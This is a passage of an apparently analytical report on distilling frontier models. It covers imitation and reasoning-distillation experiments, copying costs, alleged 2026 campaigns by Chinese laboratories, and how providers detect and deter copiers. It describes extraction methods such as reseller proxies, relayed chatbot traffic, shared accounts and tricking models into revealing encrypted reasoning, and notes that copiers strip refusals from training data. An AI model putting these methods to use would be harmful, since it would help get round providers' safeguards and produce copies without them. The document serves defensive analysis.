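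Tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little or no improvement, and more imitation data did not help. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, the student models did worse after the general training. Gudibande and colleagues then built a narrow training set by having ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions and answers.

| Student | Before imitation | After general imitation | After narrow imitation |
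|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow imitation closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger student and ChatGPT. For a provider restricting one skill, the last column matters more than the results people usually cite from this paper as evidence that copying fails, because someone who wants a model that finds vulnerabilities doesn't need to reproduce the teacher's other skills.

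These results are old, and the models were weak even then. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a better starting model helps much more than additional imitation data, and copiers can now start with far better models. The experiments also stopped after supervised fine-tuning and used answers without long reasoning.

### Learning from worked solutions

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and several smaller models, called students, trained on text that R1 had generated. *CoT Distillation and Rejection-Sampling FT*, a set of course notes, reports that the students were trained on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial reasoning model of the time. Brain Drip's *Distillation for Reasoning* reports that the 7-billion-parameter student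 scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

*s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer samples. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model, and added a technique that makes the Qwen model think for longer. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, rose from about 27% to 57%. That is nine more correct answers, which is still a large gain for 1,000 examples.

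A thousand examples can't have taught the student much mathematics. It more likely learned to use knowledge it already had, by working in steps and checking its results. But Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that when they transferred only patterns of reasoning and no new knowledge, students improved on the easier questions and got worse on the hardest. The problems that require a restricted ability are presumably among the hardest, so 1,000 examples are unlikely to be enough to copy it.

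All these tests used mathematics, where problems are short and answers are easy to check. Finding a flaw in a large program takes many rounds of reading code, running it and revising a guess. Someone copying a model can often check the result, because a working test case crashes the program, but the trace is much longer and depends on tools.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that tests of copying should continue past fine-tuning, because a rival laboratory would. They trained student models on the same mathematics questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one followed by the other. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and the combination beat both.

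To explain this, they measured pass@*k*, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. Distillation raised it for large *k*, which means the student could now occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before. Reinforcement learning made the student succeed more often on the first try. A student that goes from never solving a problem to solving it once in 50 attempts is still useless to anyone who needs an answer, but reinforcement learning now has a correct solution to reinforce. A copier can therefore benefit from answers that barely improve the student at first.

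Javaheri and colleagues also tested two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They compared students trained on the models' complete hidden reasoning with students trained on material based only on the answers and reasoning summaries that customers see. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed about equally well. The largest student in these comparisons had 3 billion parameters and every task was mathematical, so the result may not hold for a frontier-sized student or a long hacking task. But it shows that a provider can't measure the benefit of hiding its model's reasoning by testing a student immediately after fine-tuning.

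### OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment

OpenAI studied a similar question about cybersecurity in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. It started every training run from the same pretrained student. The teacher's material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version of the student learned from what a customer normally sees, namely final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning.

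OpenAI trained the student models with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning that O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes as lightweight. It tested them on cybersecurity benchmarks at several inference budgets, or limits on how much computation a student can use for an answer.

| Stage | Student with exact reasoning compared with student with visible content |
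|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | Generally better |
| After reinforcement learning, smaller inference budgets | Worse |
| After reinforcement learning, largest inference budget tested | Better |

Some of the coverage omits the middle row. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", while *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, from the Spanish outlet OKdiario, adds that the other student won when both had less computation.

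A possible explanation is that the student trained on exact traces learned to reason at length, so it did badly when a small budget cut it off and well when it had room to finish. If so, the advantage would matter most to an attacker who can afford long runs against a valuable target, and less to one who wants to scan many programs cheaply.

The results support a modest version of OpenAI's conclusion that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. They are consistent with Javaheri and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning removes much of the advantage of hidden reasoning, although here some of the advantage remained at the budget that matters most for difficult work. The experiment needs to be repeated elsewhere because it comes from one company, which has a commercial interest in keeping its reasoning private.

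The comparison also leaves open the bigger question of how much a copier can learn from visible answers alone. Both students learned from the teacher, so the difference between them shows only what exact reasoning adds to visible answers. That difference could be small because hidden reasoning teaches little, or because visible answers already teach a great deal. To find out how much a copier can still learn, a provider that withholds its reasoning also needs to test a student that learned nothing from the teacher.

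### When the public tier teaches the restricted skill

OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless coding and defensive answers may learn skills that also apply to attacks. This is a serious problem for two-tier access, because a public model can refuse every request to find a vulnerability and still explain thousands of times why a memory error occurs, which inputs trigger it and how to repair it. Each answer is useful to the customer who asked, but a model trained on all of them could learn a fair amount about finding memory errors.

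How much of a restricted skill can be copied depends on how much the restricted tasks overlap with the tasks in the available answers. Gudibande and colleagues' student models improved where the training data covered the test and hardly anywhere else. Debugging covers a large part of finding vulnerabilities, but much less of combining several small flaws into a working attack on a well-defended system. A vetted tier would therefore protect the skill of combining flaws better than the skill of finding them. Anthropic lets the public use Fable to search for vulnerabilities, so a student model can learn to find flaws directly from those answers.

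Blocking requests seems to make copying harder. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards stopped a rival from getting the answers it wanted to use to improve its own model's cyber capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the rival could have learned much of the same thing from answers that the safeguards allow, but the provider can find out by training student models on such answers itself.

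In an invented example, the provider of the vulnerability-finding model makes four versions of a student, a strong open-weight model. The first version gets no extra training, and the other three get the same reinforcement learning. The provider then tests all four on a private set of programs with known flaws.

| Version of the student | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 30% |
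| Answers from the public version, then reinforcement learning | 38% |
| Answers from the vetted version, then reinforcement learning | 52% |
| The restricted model itself | 70% |

The student's score rose from 20% to 38% with answers from the public version, but the student would have gained 10 of those 18 points from reinforcement learning alone. The public answers added the other 8 points, a fifth of the 40-point gap that remained after reinforcement learning alone, so in this case the public tier leaks some of the skill. The vetted answers added 22 points, or 55% of the gap.

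The provider should repeat the test with more answers, a stronger student and several inference budgets. If OpenAI had tested only one budget, its conclusion could have depended on which one it chose. If scores are still rising at the largest training set the provider can test, it should treat them as a lower bound on how much capability can be copied, because a rival may collect more answers.

### The price of a copy

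Buying answers from a model is cheap compared with training it. The table again uses GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens and leaves out the smaller charge for prompts. The token counts for reasoning samples are assumptions. The figure of 16 million exchanges comes from IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, which gives it as a minimum for the campaigns involving three companies that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

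| Training set | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the *s1* set | 1,000 × 10,000 tokens | $400 |
| Gudibande and colleagues' largest set | 150 million tokens | $6,000 |
| The size of the R1 student set | 800,000 × 10,000 tokens | $320,000 |
| The February 2026 campaigns | 16 million × 2,000 tokens | $1.28 million |

O’Shei points out that customers also pay for the hidden reasoning. If a model writes four hidden tokens for every visible one, the last figure rises to $6.4 million. Copiers may pay less than the list price by sharing flat-rate subscriptions among many people.

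Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The $6.4 million would be about 6% of that, and training current frontier models has probably cost far more. A price rise large enough to deter a rival laboratory would also drive away ordinary customers.

Besides the answers, the copier needs a base model strong enough to learn from them and the computing power to train it. The base model is free to download if an open-weight one will do. Fine-tuning a small student on a few thousand examples is within a hobbyist's budget, but training a frontier-sized one on billions of tokens takes a data centre. Reinforcement learning takes even more computing power, and Javaheri and colleagues call it the most compute-intensive part of post-training. It also requires many problems whose answers can be checked reliably. For the invented model, that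 means thousands of flawed programs, a safe place to run them and people who can tell when the student has cheated.

The hobbyist's $8,000 therefore buys slightly more training text than Gudibande and colleagues ever used, but training on it may not produce a useful vulnerability finder. Copying mostly saves a rival laboratory time.

### What happens to the safeguards

OpenAI warns that a student model can learn advanced capabilities "without inheriting the safeguards", but Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models inherited some of ChatGPT's caution. Models trained on more imitation data wrote less toxic text on a standard test, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does.

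The two findings are compatible. A refusal is text, so a student that trains on refusals will learn to refuse. Gudibande and colleagues trained their student on ordinary conversations, which included ChatGPT's refusals. A copier who wants a hacking tool would delete the refusals from the training set. Even if a few remained, the copier could retrain the student until it complied, because they would have its weights. Reinforcement learning for finding flaws would also reward the student only for attempting a task.

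The other safeguards aren't in the text that a student model copies. The provider's input and output classifiers are separate programs on its own computers, and its monitoring, identity checks and power to close accounts are also separate from the model. A student can run without any of these, however many of the teacher's answers it was trained on. An assessor should assume that a deliberate copy has no safeguards, although a hobbyist who trains carelessly on public answers may end up with a cautious student.

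### How much Chinese laboratories owe to copying

In September 2026, three American agencies made the strongest official claim so far about what copying can do. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say it significantly shortens their timelines and cuts their costs.

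The accused companies have disputed parts of this. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek published its R1 work in *Nature* in 2025, it told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its pre-training web text would have included some AI-generated material.

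The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but weaker evidence of how much it improved the finished models, which depends on how good the models would have been without it. The companies could test this by training a model with and without the data. Outsiders can't, and similar answers from two models aren't conclusive, as IBTimes UK notes, because models can resemble one another for other reasons.

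The advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out early that year. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, though August is still outside the period they give. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the campaigns, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory alone for what went into a particular model.

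The number of tokens doesn't settle how much capability can be copied either. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. That small share doesn't rule out a large effect, because post-training sets are always small beside pre-training sets, and the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 improved greatly on 800,000 samples.

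Better evidence for the sceptics comes from how Chinese laboratories describe their training. Hugging Face's survey found that several of them distil mainly from their own models. DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain with reinforcement learning, then merged the experts into V4 by on-policy distillation. Z.AI used an earlier version of GLM-5 to restore skills that later training had damaged. These methods need the teacher's probabilities, which the laboratories have for their own models but can't get as ordinary customers of Claude or GPT. But these are the companies' own accounts, and a company that had trained its experts on answers from another company's model would have little reason to mention it.

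A newer allegation is no easier to check. In October, IBTimes UK repeated a report in The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. The report cited anonymous sources, and nobody has published the logs or training data that would confirm it.

Copying has probably helped these laboratories, perhaps considerably, in areas such as coding and tool use. The experiments make this plausible, since laboratories with a strong base model and their own reinforcement learning gain the most from a few hundred thousand good answers. The experiments also count against the "critical core" claim, because such laboratories can improve a great deal without the answers. If the invented provider stopped all copying tomorrow, a capable rival would probably still build a vulnerability finder, but later.

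## Telling a copying campaign from ordinary customers

Copying a model's behaviour takes a great many prompts, which the provider can log. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 finding copying campaigns on their systems, some spread over thousands of accounts. These campaigns are hard to find because a single request from a copier usually looks like ordinary work. Honest customers also outnumber copiers so heavily that even an accurate detector will flag more innocent customers than copiers.

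### The campaigns on record

In February 2026, Google described an attempt to clone its Gemini model with more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese laboratories and accused them of distillation attacks.

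Three more reports appeared in September. NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory on the 8th, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on the 10th, and OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on the 30th. Three news articles included the main figures from Anthropic's report: The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In November, OpenAI added figures for the accounts it acts against each week.

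| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Volume | Target | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Unnamed companies and researchers | Over 100,000 requests | Gemini | The number of requests |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Claude's reasoning and its grading of answers | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata that led to specific researchers |
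| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Claude's reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Claude's coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Lists of the models and skills that companies targeted |
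| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Claude's reasoning, to train Qwen models | One fixed prompt that all the accounts shared |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July | Claude's answers and reasoning | Customer requests relayed through 5,380 accounts |
| 10 September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July | Claude's answers | Relayed customer conversations |
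| 30 September | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July | Protected reasoning | None published for the attribution |
| 20 November | OpenAI | DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot AI, for some campaigns | Action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week | Often protected reasoning | The number of accounts |

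Anthropic disclosed three campaigns in February that together used about 24,000 accounts. Its September report covers seven Chinese laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. The rows can't be added together because the agencies and companies are probably describing some of the same traffic.

If Anthropic's counts are right, public exposure did not stop the copying. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million exchanges in the February report to 23 million for May to July. DeepSeek's went from 150,000 to 12 million in two weeks. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

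Copiers have also reached Anthropic's more capable models. Most of the misuse in the September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This may be the same case the NSA, CISA and FBI describe, in which they say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

### How far to trust the accusations

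Nearly all of this evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic claimed high confidence in its February attributions, citing network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, industry partners who had seen the same activity. An outsider would need those records to check the claim. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot and declined to say more "for security reasons". This is a reasonable excuse, because publishing the clues helps future copiers, but it means readers have to take the company's word for the attribution.

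The accusers also have their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips. The American government has restricted those exports, so the agencies aren't neutral either.

OpenAI and Anthropic both described copiers who saved encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out as plain text in another. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and that the attacks no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the researchers' report. These accounts make it more credible that somebody tried the method, but they don't help identify who. Similarly, in the Alibaba case, the fact that thousands of accounts sent the same unusual prompt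 is strong evidence of one coordinated campaign, but attributing it to Alibaba requires other evidence.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the agencies' accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Moonshot's denial in July concerned whether Kimi K3 came from distillation and didn't address the relaying of customers' requests, which Anthropic made public only in September.

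The agencies write that the campaigns "likely" took place with the Chinese government's awareness. The Next Web points out that this awareness doesn't mean the government directed the campaigns.

Several organisations with separate records report similar behaviour, so the campaigns probably happened roughly as the companies describe. It is less certain who was behind a particular group of accounts, especially when the accuser gives no reasons.

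### Why identity checks don't settle it

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Perfect identity checks would have prevented the laboratories in the table from using Claude directly. Anthropic says they got in largely through fraudulent accounts and commercial services that resell access.

These resellers, or proxies, hold many accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts were on Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms, and whenever Anthropic banned one, a new one replaced it. American agencies describe a grey market in such proxies, which they call "transfer stations". The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running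 its own proxy service through an undisclosed shell company. A proxy's operator can save every question and answer that passes through it, so a laboratory that owned one could collect training data while the proxy's customers paid for the answers.

Other copiers share accounts that someone opened legitimately. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and divide them among teams of developers. An identity check at sign-up shows who opened an account, but not who later uses it or where the answers go.

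Copying campaigns are harder to spot when customers use a model through a cloud partner or an aggregator, a service that offers models from several developers through one interface. The agencies say that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, so the developer may see one large business customer instead of thousands of people. The cloud company or aggregator may know more, but the developer depends on its checks and its willingness to share what it finds.

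The relays that Anthropic describes make it harder to tell a copier from a customer. When people asked Moonshot's Kimi chatbot a question, Moonshot sometimes sent it to Claude, showed them Claude's answer as if Kimi had written it, and kept the exchange as training data. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same. These users had real questions and, according to Anthropic, didn't know where their prompts were going. In one case, a conversation relayed through DeepSeek exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

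A copier may not need an account. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors. Others can collect conversations that users post online, as Gudibande and colleagues did. Identity checks can't stop a real customer from publishing or selling a conversation.

Special programmes for trusted users can be a weak point too. Anthropic found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. A provider of a vulnerability-finding model would want to admit security researchers to its vetted tier, so it should expect copiers to pose as them.

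Identity checks are still useful because they make accounts harder to replace. A copier who loses a free account can open another with a new email address, but one who loses access through a vetted organisation has to find another organisation willing to take the risk.

### Warning signs

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt used by copiers, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write this prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because it saw variations of it tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

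The signs below come from Anthropic's February post, the agencies' advisory and The Next Web's account of it. Each sign has at least one plausible innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Why copying can produce it | Who else might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of similar prompts about one skill | A training set needs many examples of the same task | A company processing documents with a template |
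| Requests to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer | Reasoning is valuable training data, and the provider withholds it | A student who wants to understand the answer |
| Bulk grading of answers against a set of criteria | The grades can guide a student model's reinforcement learning | A business testing its own chatbot |
| A new account that immediately uses its full allowance | The copier wants as much as possible before a ban | A start-up on the day it launches a product |
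| Far more use than a subscription normally gets | Several people share one flat-rate account | One programmer running automated coding tools |
| One account in use from many network addresses | A reseller serves many customers through it | An employee who travels |
| Shared payment methods and synchronised requests across accounts | One operator controls them all | An employer that pays for its staff's accounts |
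| A sudden move to a newly released model | The copier wants answers from the best model available | Any keen developer |

The last sign was clear in MiniMax's campaign. Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

The number of requests from each account tells a provider less than one might expect.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
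|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | About 43,000, or 470 a day |
| Three laboratories, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56, or 6 a day |
| OpenAI's July spike, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4, or 2 a day |

A daily limit on each account might have slowed the Alibaba campaign. It would not have affected the people who sent OpenAI an average of two suspicious requests a day, which is fewer than many ordinary users send in a morning. OpenAI had to find them by the content of their requests and by what their accounts had in common.

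### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose the invented provider's public version has 1,000,000 accounts, and copiers control 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The provider builds a detector that flags 95% of the copiers' accounts and 1% of the honest customers' accounts.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Honest customers | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
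| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or about 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged account belongs to a copier:

*P*(copier | flag) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The detector is accurate, but most of its flags are wrong because honest customers so outnumber copiers that 1% of them is far more people than 95% of the copiers. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Catching every copier would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. Half the flags would be right if the detector wrongly flagged about one honest customer in 1,050, and nine in ten would be right if it wrongly flagged about one in 9,500.

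These numbers are invented, and the real share of copiers might be higher or lower. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but the public figures don't show what share of reviewed accounts that is, or how often OpenAI is wrong.

If the provider banned every flagged account, about ten honest customers would lose access for each copier. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, shows what this might look like. On 8 November, many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, some without any notice. Most of them had resold API credit, shared accounts or bought subscriptions in cheaper countries. Others said they had only used their accounts normally, though people who have lost an account have an obvious reason to say this. OpenAI had made no public statement when the report appeared, so nobody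 outside the company could tell whether the closures targeted distillation, account sharing or something else.

The same report describes a clearer mistake, in which OpenAI suspended a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later. Anyone who offers a model for finding vulnerabilities will have many customers whose normal work resembles an attack.

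The provider should therefore investigate a flagged account before concluding that the customer is copying the model. It can check payment records, ask the customer what the work is for, or temporarily lower the account's limits. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, but The Next Web objects that every false alarm would then give an ordinary customer worse answers and no way of knowing it.

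### Looking at groups of accounts

A provider can distinguish copying campaigns from ordinary customers much better if it links accounts that seem to have the same operator and judges each group together. A detector may wrongly flag one honest account by chance, but it is unlikely to wrongly flag most of the accounts in an honest group.

Suppose the hypothetical provider sorts all its accounts into groups of equal size and never puts a copier and an honest customer in the same group. Suppose also that the detector's mistakes are independent, so a false alarm about one account doesn't make a false alarm about another more likely.

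| Group size | Rule for flagging a group | Copying groups flagged | Honest groups flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The account is flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 2 | Both accounts are flagged | 451 of 500 | 50 | 90% |
| 5 | At least 3 accounts are flagged | 200 of 200 | 2 | 99% |
| 100 | At least 10 accounts are flagged | 10 of 10 | Almost certainly none | Nearly 100% |

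The chance that the detector wrongly flags both accounts in an honest pair is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With 499,500 honest pairs, the provider should expect about 50 false alarms. The detector catches slightly fewer copiers, because it now has to flag both members of a pair, but 90% of its flags are right.

In practice, a detector's mistakes aren't independent. If a company gives 100 employees the same automated tool for testing code, the detector may flag all of them for the same reason. Suppose it flags 20 honest groups of 100 accounts this way, along with 10 groups that belong to copiers. Only a third of the 30 flagged groups would then be copiers. This is still a large improvement, because a small team can investigate 30 groups properly but would struggle with 10,940 separate accounts.

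The grouping will also contain mistakes. When a copier buys access through a reseller, shared payment details and network addresses may lead the provider to group the copier with all of the reseller's customers. Most of those customers may be breaking the rules on resale or location without copying anything. For example, Anthropic found a network of 20,000 accounts that mixed copiers' requests with unrelated ones. Closing the entire network stops the copier for a while, but the provider shouldn't count every closed account as a copier's.

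The companies already work this way. Exame reports that Anthropic used the fixed prompt to attribute the activity of more than 3,500 accounts to one coordinated effort. OKdiario reports that OpenAI looks for signals in requests and accounts, and acts against the whole network once it confirms a violation. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also began limiting the number of paid accounts on one device or payment card in early November. Groups that span several providers are harder to find, so the companies and agencies want to share technical indicators.

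### What a provider can't learn from queries alone

Many detectors depend on copiers asking unusual questions. *MISLEADER* (2025), a paper on defending models against extraction, points out that most existing defences don't yet deal with copiers whose questions look normal. Moonshot's alleged relay, for example, sent Claude questions from real chatbot users, so the questions themselves may not have been unusual.

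Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studied mathematically whether watching queries could ever guarantee protection against copying. An observational defence, in Karchmer's sense, examines a customer's queries and tries to detect extraction. A provider wants the defence to be complete, meaning that honest customers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it stops anyone who is trying to reverse-engineer the model.

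There was some reason to hope that a detector could protect a model from copying. A model can be hard to learn from the queries honest customers send, but much easier to learn from specially chosen ones. If a detector blocked everything that didn't look honest, copiers could no longer use the chosen queries, and the difficulty of learning from honest ones would protect the model.

Karchmer proved that this approach fails for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. The proof covers efficient detectors, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is extremely hard.

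In that problem, someone has a secret string of ones and zeros and gives out clues about it. Each clue is a list of positions in the string and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If every clue is correct, ordinary algebra is enough to find the string quickly. There is no known fast solution when a fixed share of the clues are wrong and nobody knows which. Cryptographers have studied the problem for decades and base encryption on its difficulty.

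The proof uses covert learning, a technique Karchmer developed earlier with Ran Canetti. The copier hides a pattern in the queries that makes the answers more informative to the copier. No efficient detector can tell these queries from an honest customer's unless the assumption about noisy parity is false, so any efficient detector that lets honest customers through must also let this copier through.

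The result still applies if the provider combines queries from several accounts but looks only at the queries, because the combined set also looks like ordinary use. Linking accounts helps when it adds other evidence, such as a shared payment card, or when the copier has carelessly used the same prompt thousands of times.

Many practical defences remain possible despite the theorem. It concerns decision trees and simple mathematical distributions of queries, and nobody has shown that a copier could hide such a pattern in ordinary prompts to a large language model. It does not cover evidence from outside the queries, such as payments, devices and network addresses, and a provider can still change its answers or limit how many it gives. A detector can also be useful without a guarantee, because most copiers may be careless. Those in the Alibaba case apparently made no attempt at covert learning.

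However, someone copying a language model may not need covert learning. The experiments in the previous section show that student models can learn a good deal from answers to ordinary questions. If those answers are already useful training data, a detector that forces everyone to ask ordinary questions provides very little protection.

### Limiting what a copier gets before detection

A provider can't count on spotting every copier, but it can limit how much each one collects. The most a copier can collect is the number of accounts it controls, times the daily limit on each account, times the number of days before the provider acts.

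OpenAI first saw the July campaign on the 1st and said it had fully disrupted it by the 28th. If the invented provider also took about four weeks to catch one dishonest user in its vetted tier, that user could collect 280,000 answers at the earlier example's limit of 10,000 queries a day. That is about a third as many samples as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. With a limit of 300 a day and detection within a week, the user would get 2,100.

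The lower limit might be too strict for an organisation that scans a large code base, so the provider could start everyone at 300 and raise the limit for named projects. The provider could also compare each customer's queries with the project it approved. If a hospital has permission to scan its patient-record software but sends thousands of short exercises about unrelated programs, the provider should ask why.

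The vetted tier is also small enough for staff to check every flagged user. If 5 of its 1,000 users are copying the model, the same detector should flag about 5 copiers and 10 honest users. Only a third of the flags would be correct, but the provider knows which organisation each user belongs to and can telephone all 15.

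## Making answers less useful for training a copy

A provider that can't identify every copier can change its answers so that they still help people but are less useful for training a copy. It can return fewer numbers, hide the model's reasoning, alter the wording, or give worse answers to suspected copiers. In tests so far, the changes that weakened copies most also made the answers worse for honest customers. A copier with enough computing power could undo much of the effect of the milder changes.

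### Fewer and coarser probabilities

The easiest change is to stop returning the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written. As earlier sections explained, these probabilities can reveal a model's last layer, and they let a copier use the teacher to score the student's own attempts. A provider that doesn't want to remove them entirely can round them or return only the highest. The earlier example of an invented model completing "the function returns a null" shows how much each option reveals.

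| What the API returns | "pointer" | "value" | "byte" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Rounded to the nearest ten points | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Highest probability only | 72.1% | Hidden | Hidden |
| Text only | The word itself | Hidden | Hidden |

Rounding the probabilities barely helps, because a student model trained on the second row still learns that "value" is a good alternative and loses only the rare "byte". Showing only the highest probability hides the alternatives, but someone copying the model can find the common ones by asking the same question repeatedly.

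Some honest customers use these probabilities. For example, a customer who has the invented model assess 1,000 suspicious pieces of code might use them to decide which pieces to check first. Without them, the customer has to ask the model how confident it is, or repeat each question and count how often each answer comes up, which costs more.

Providers can also use differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs. The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggested it in their September advisory, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies acknowledge that stronger protection can make the model less accurate, and recommend combining differential privacy with rate limits and monitoring.

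If each answer has new noise with a standard deviation of σ, averaging *n* repeated answers reduces the noise to σ/√*n*, so 100 repeats remove nine-tenths of it. Differential privacy is also normally used to protect individual training records rather than to prevent copying. It guarantees that including or excluding any one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This protects a patient whose file was in the training data, but a model learns to find vulnerabilities from many thousands of records, and the guarantee doesn't hide what they have in common.

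### Hiding the reasoning

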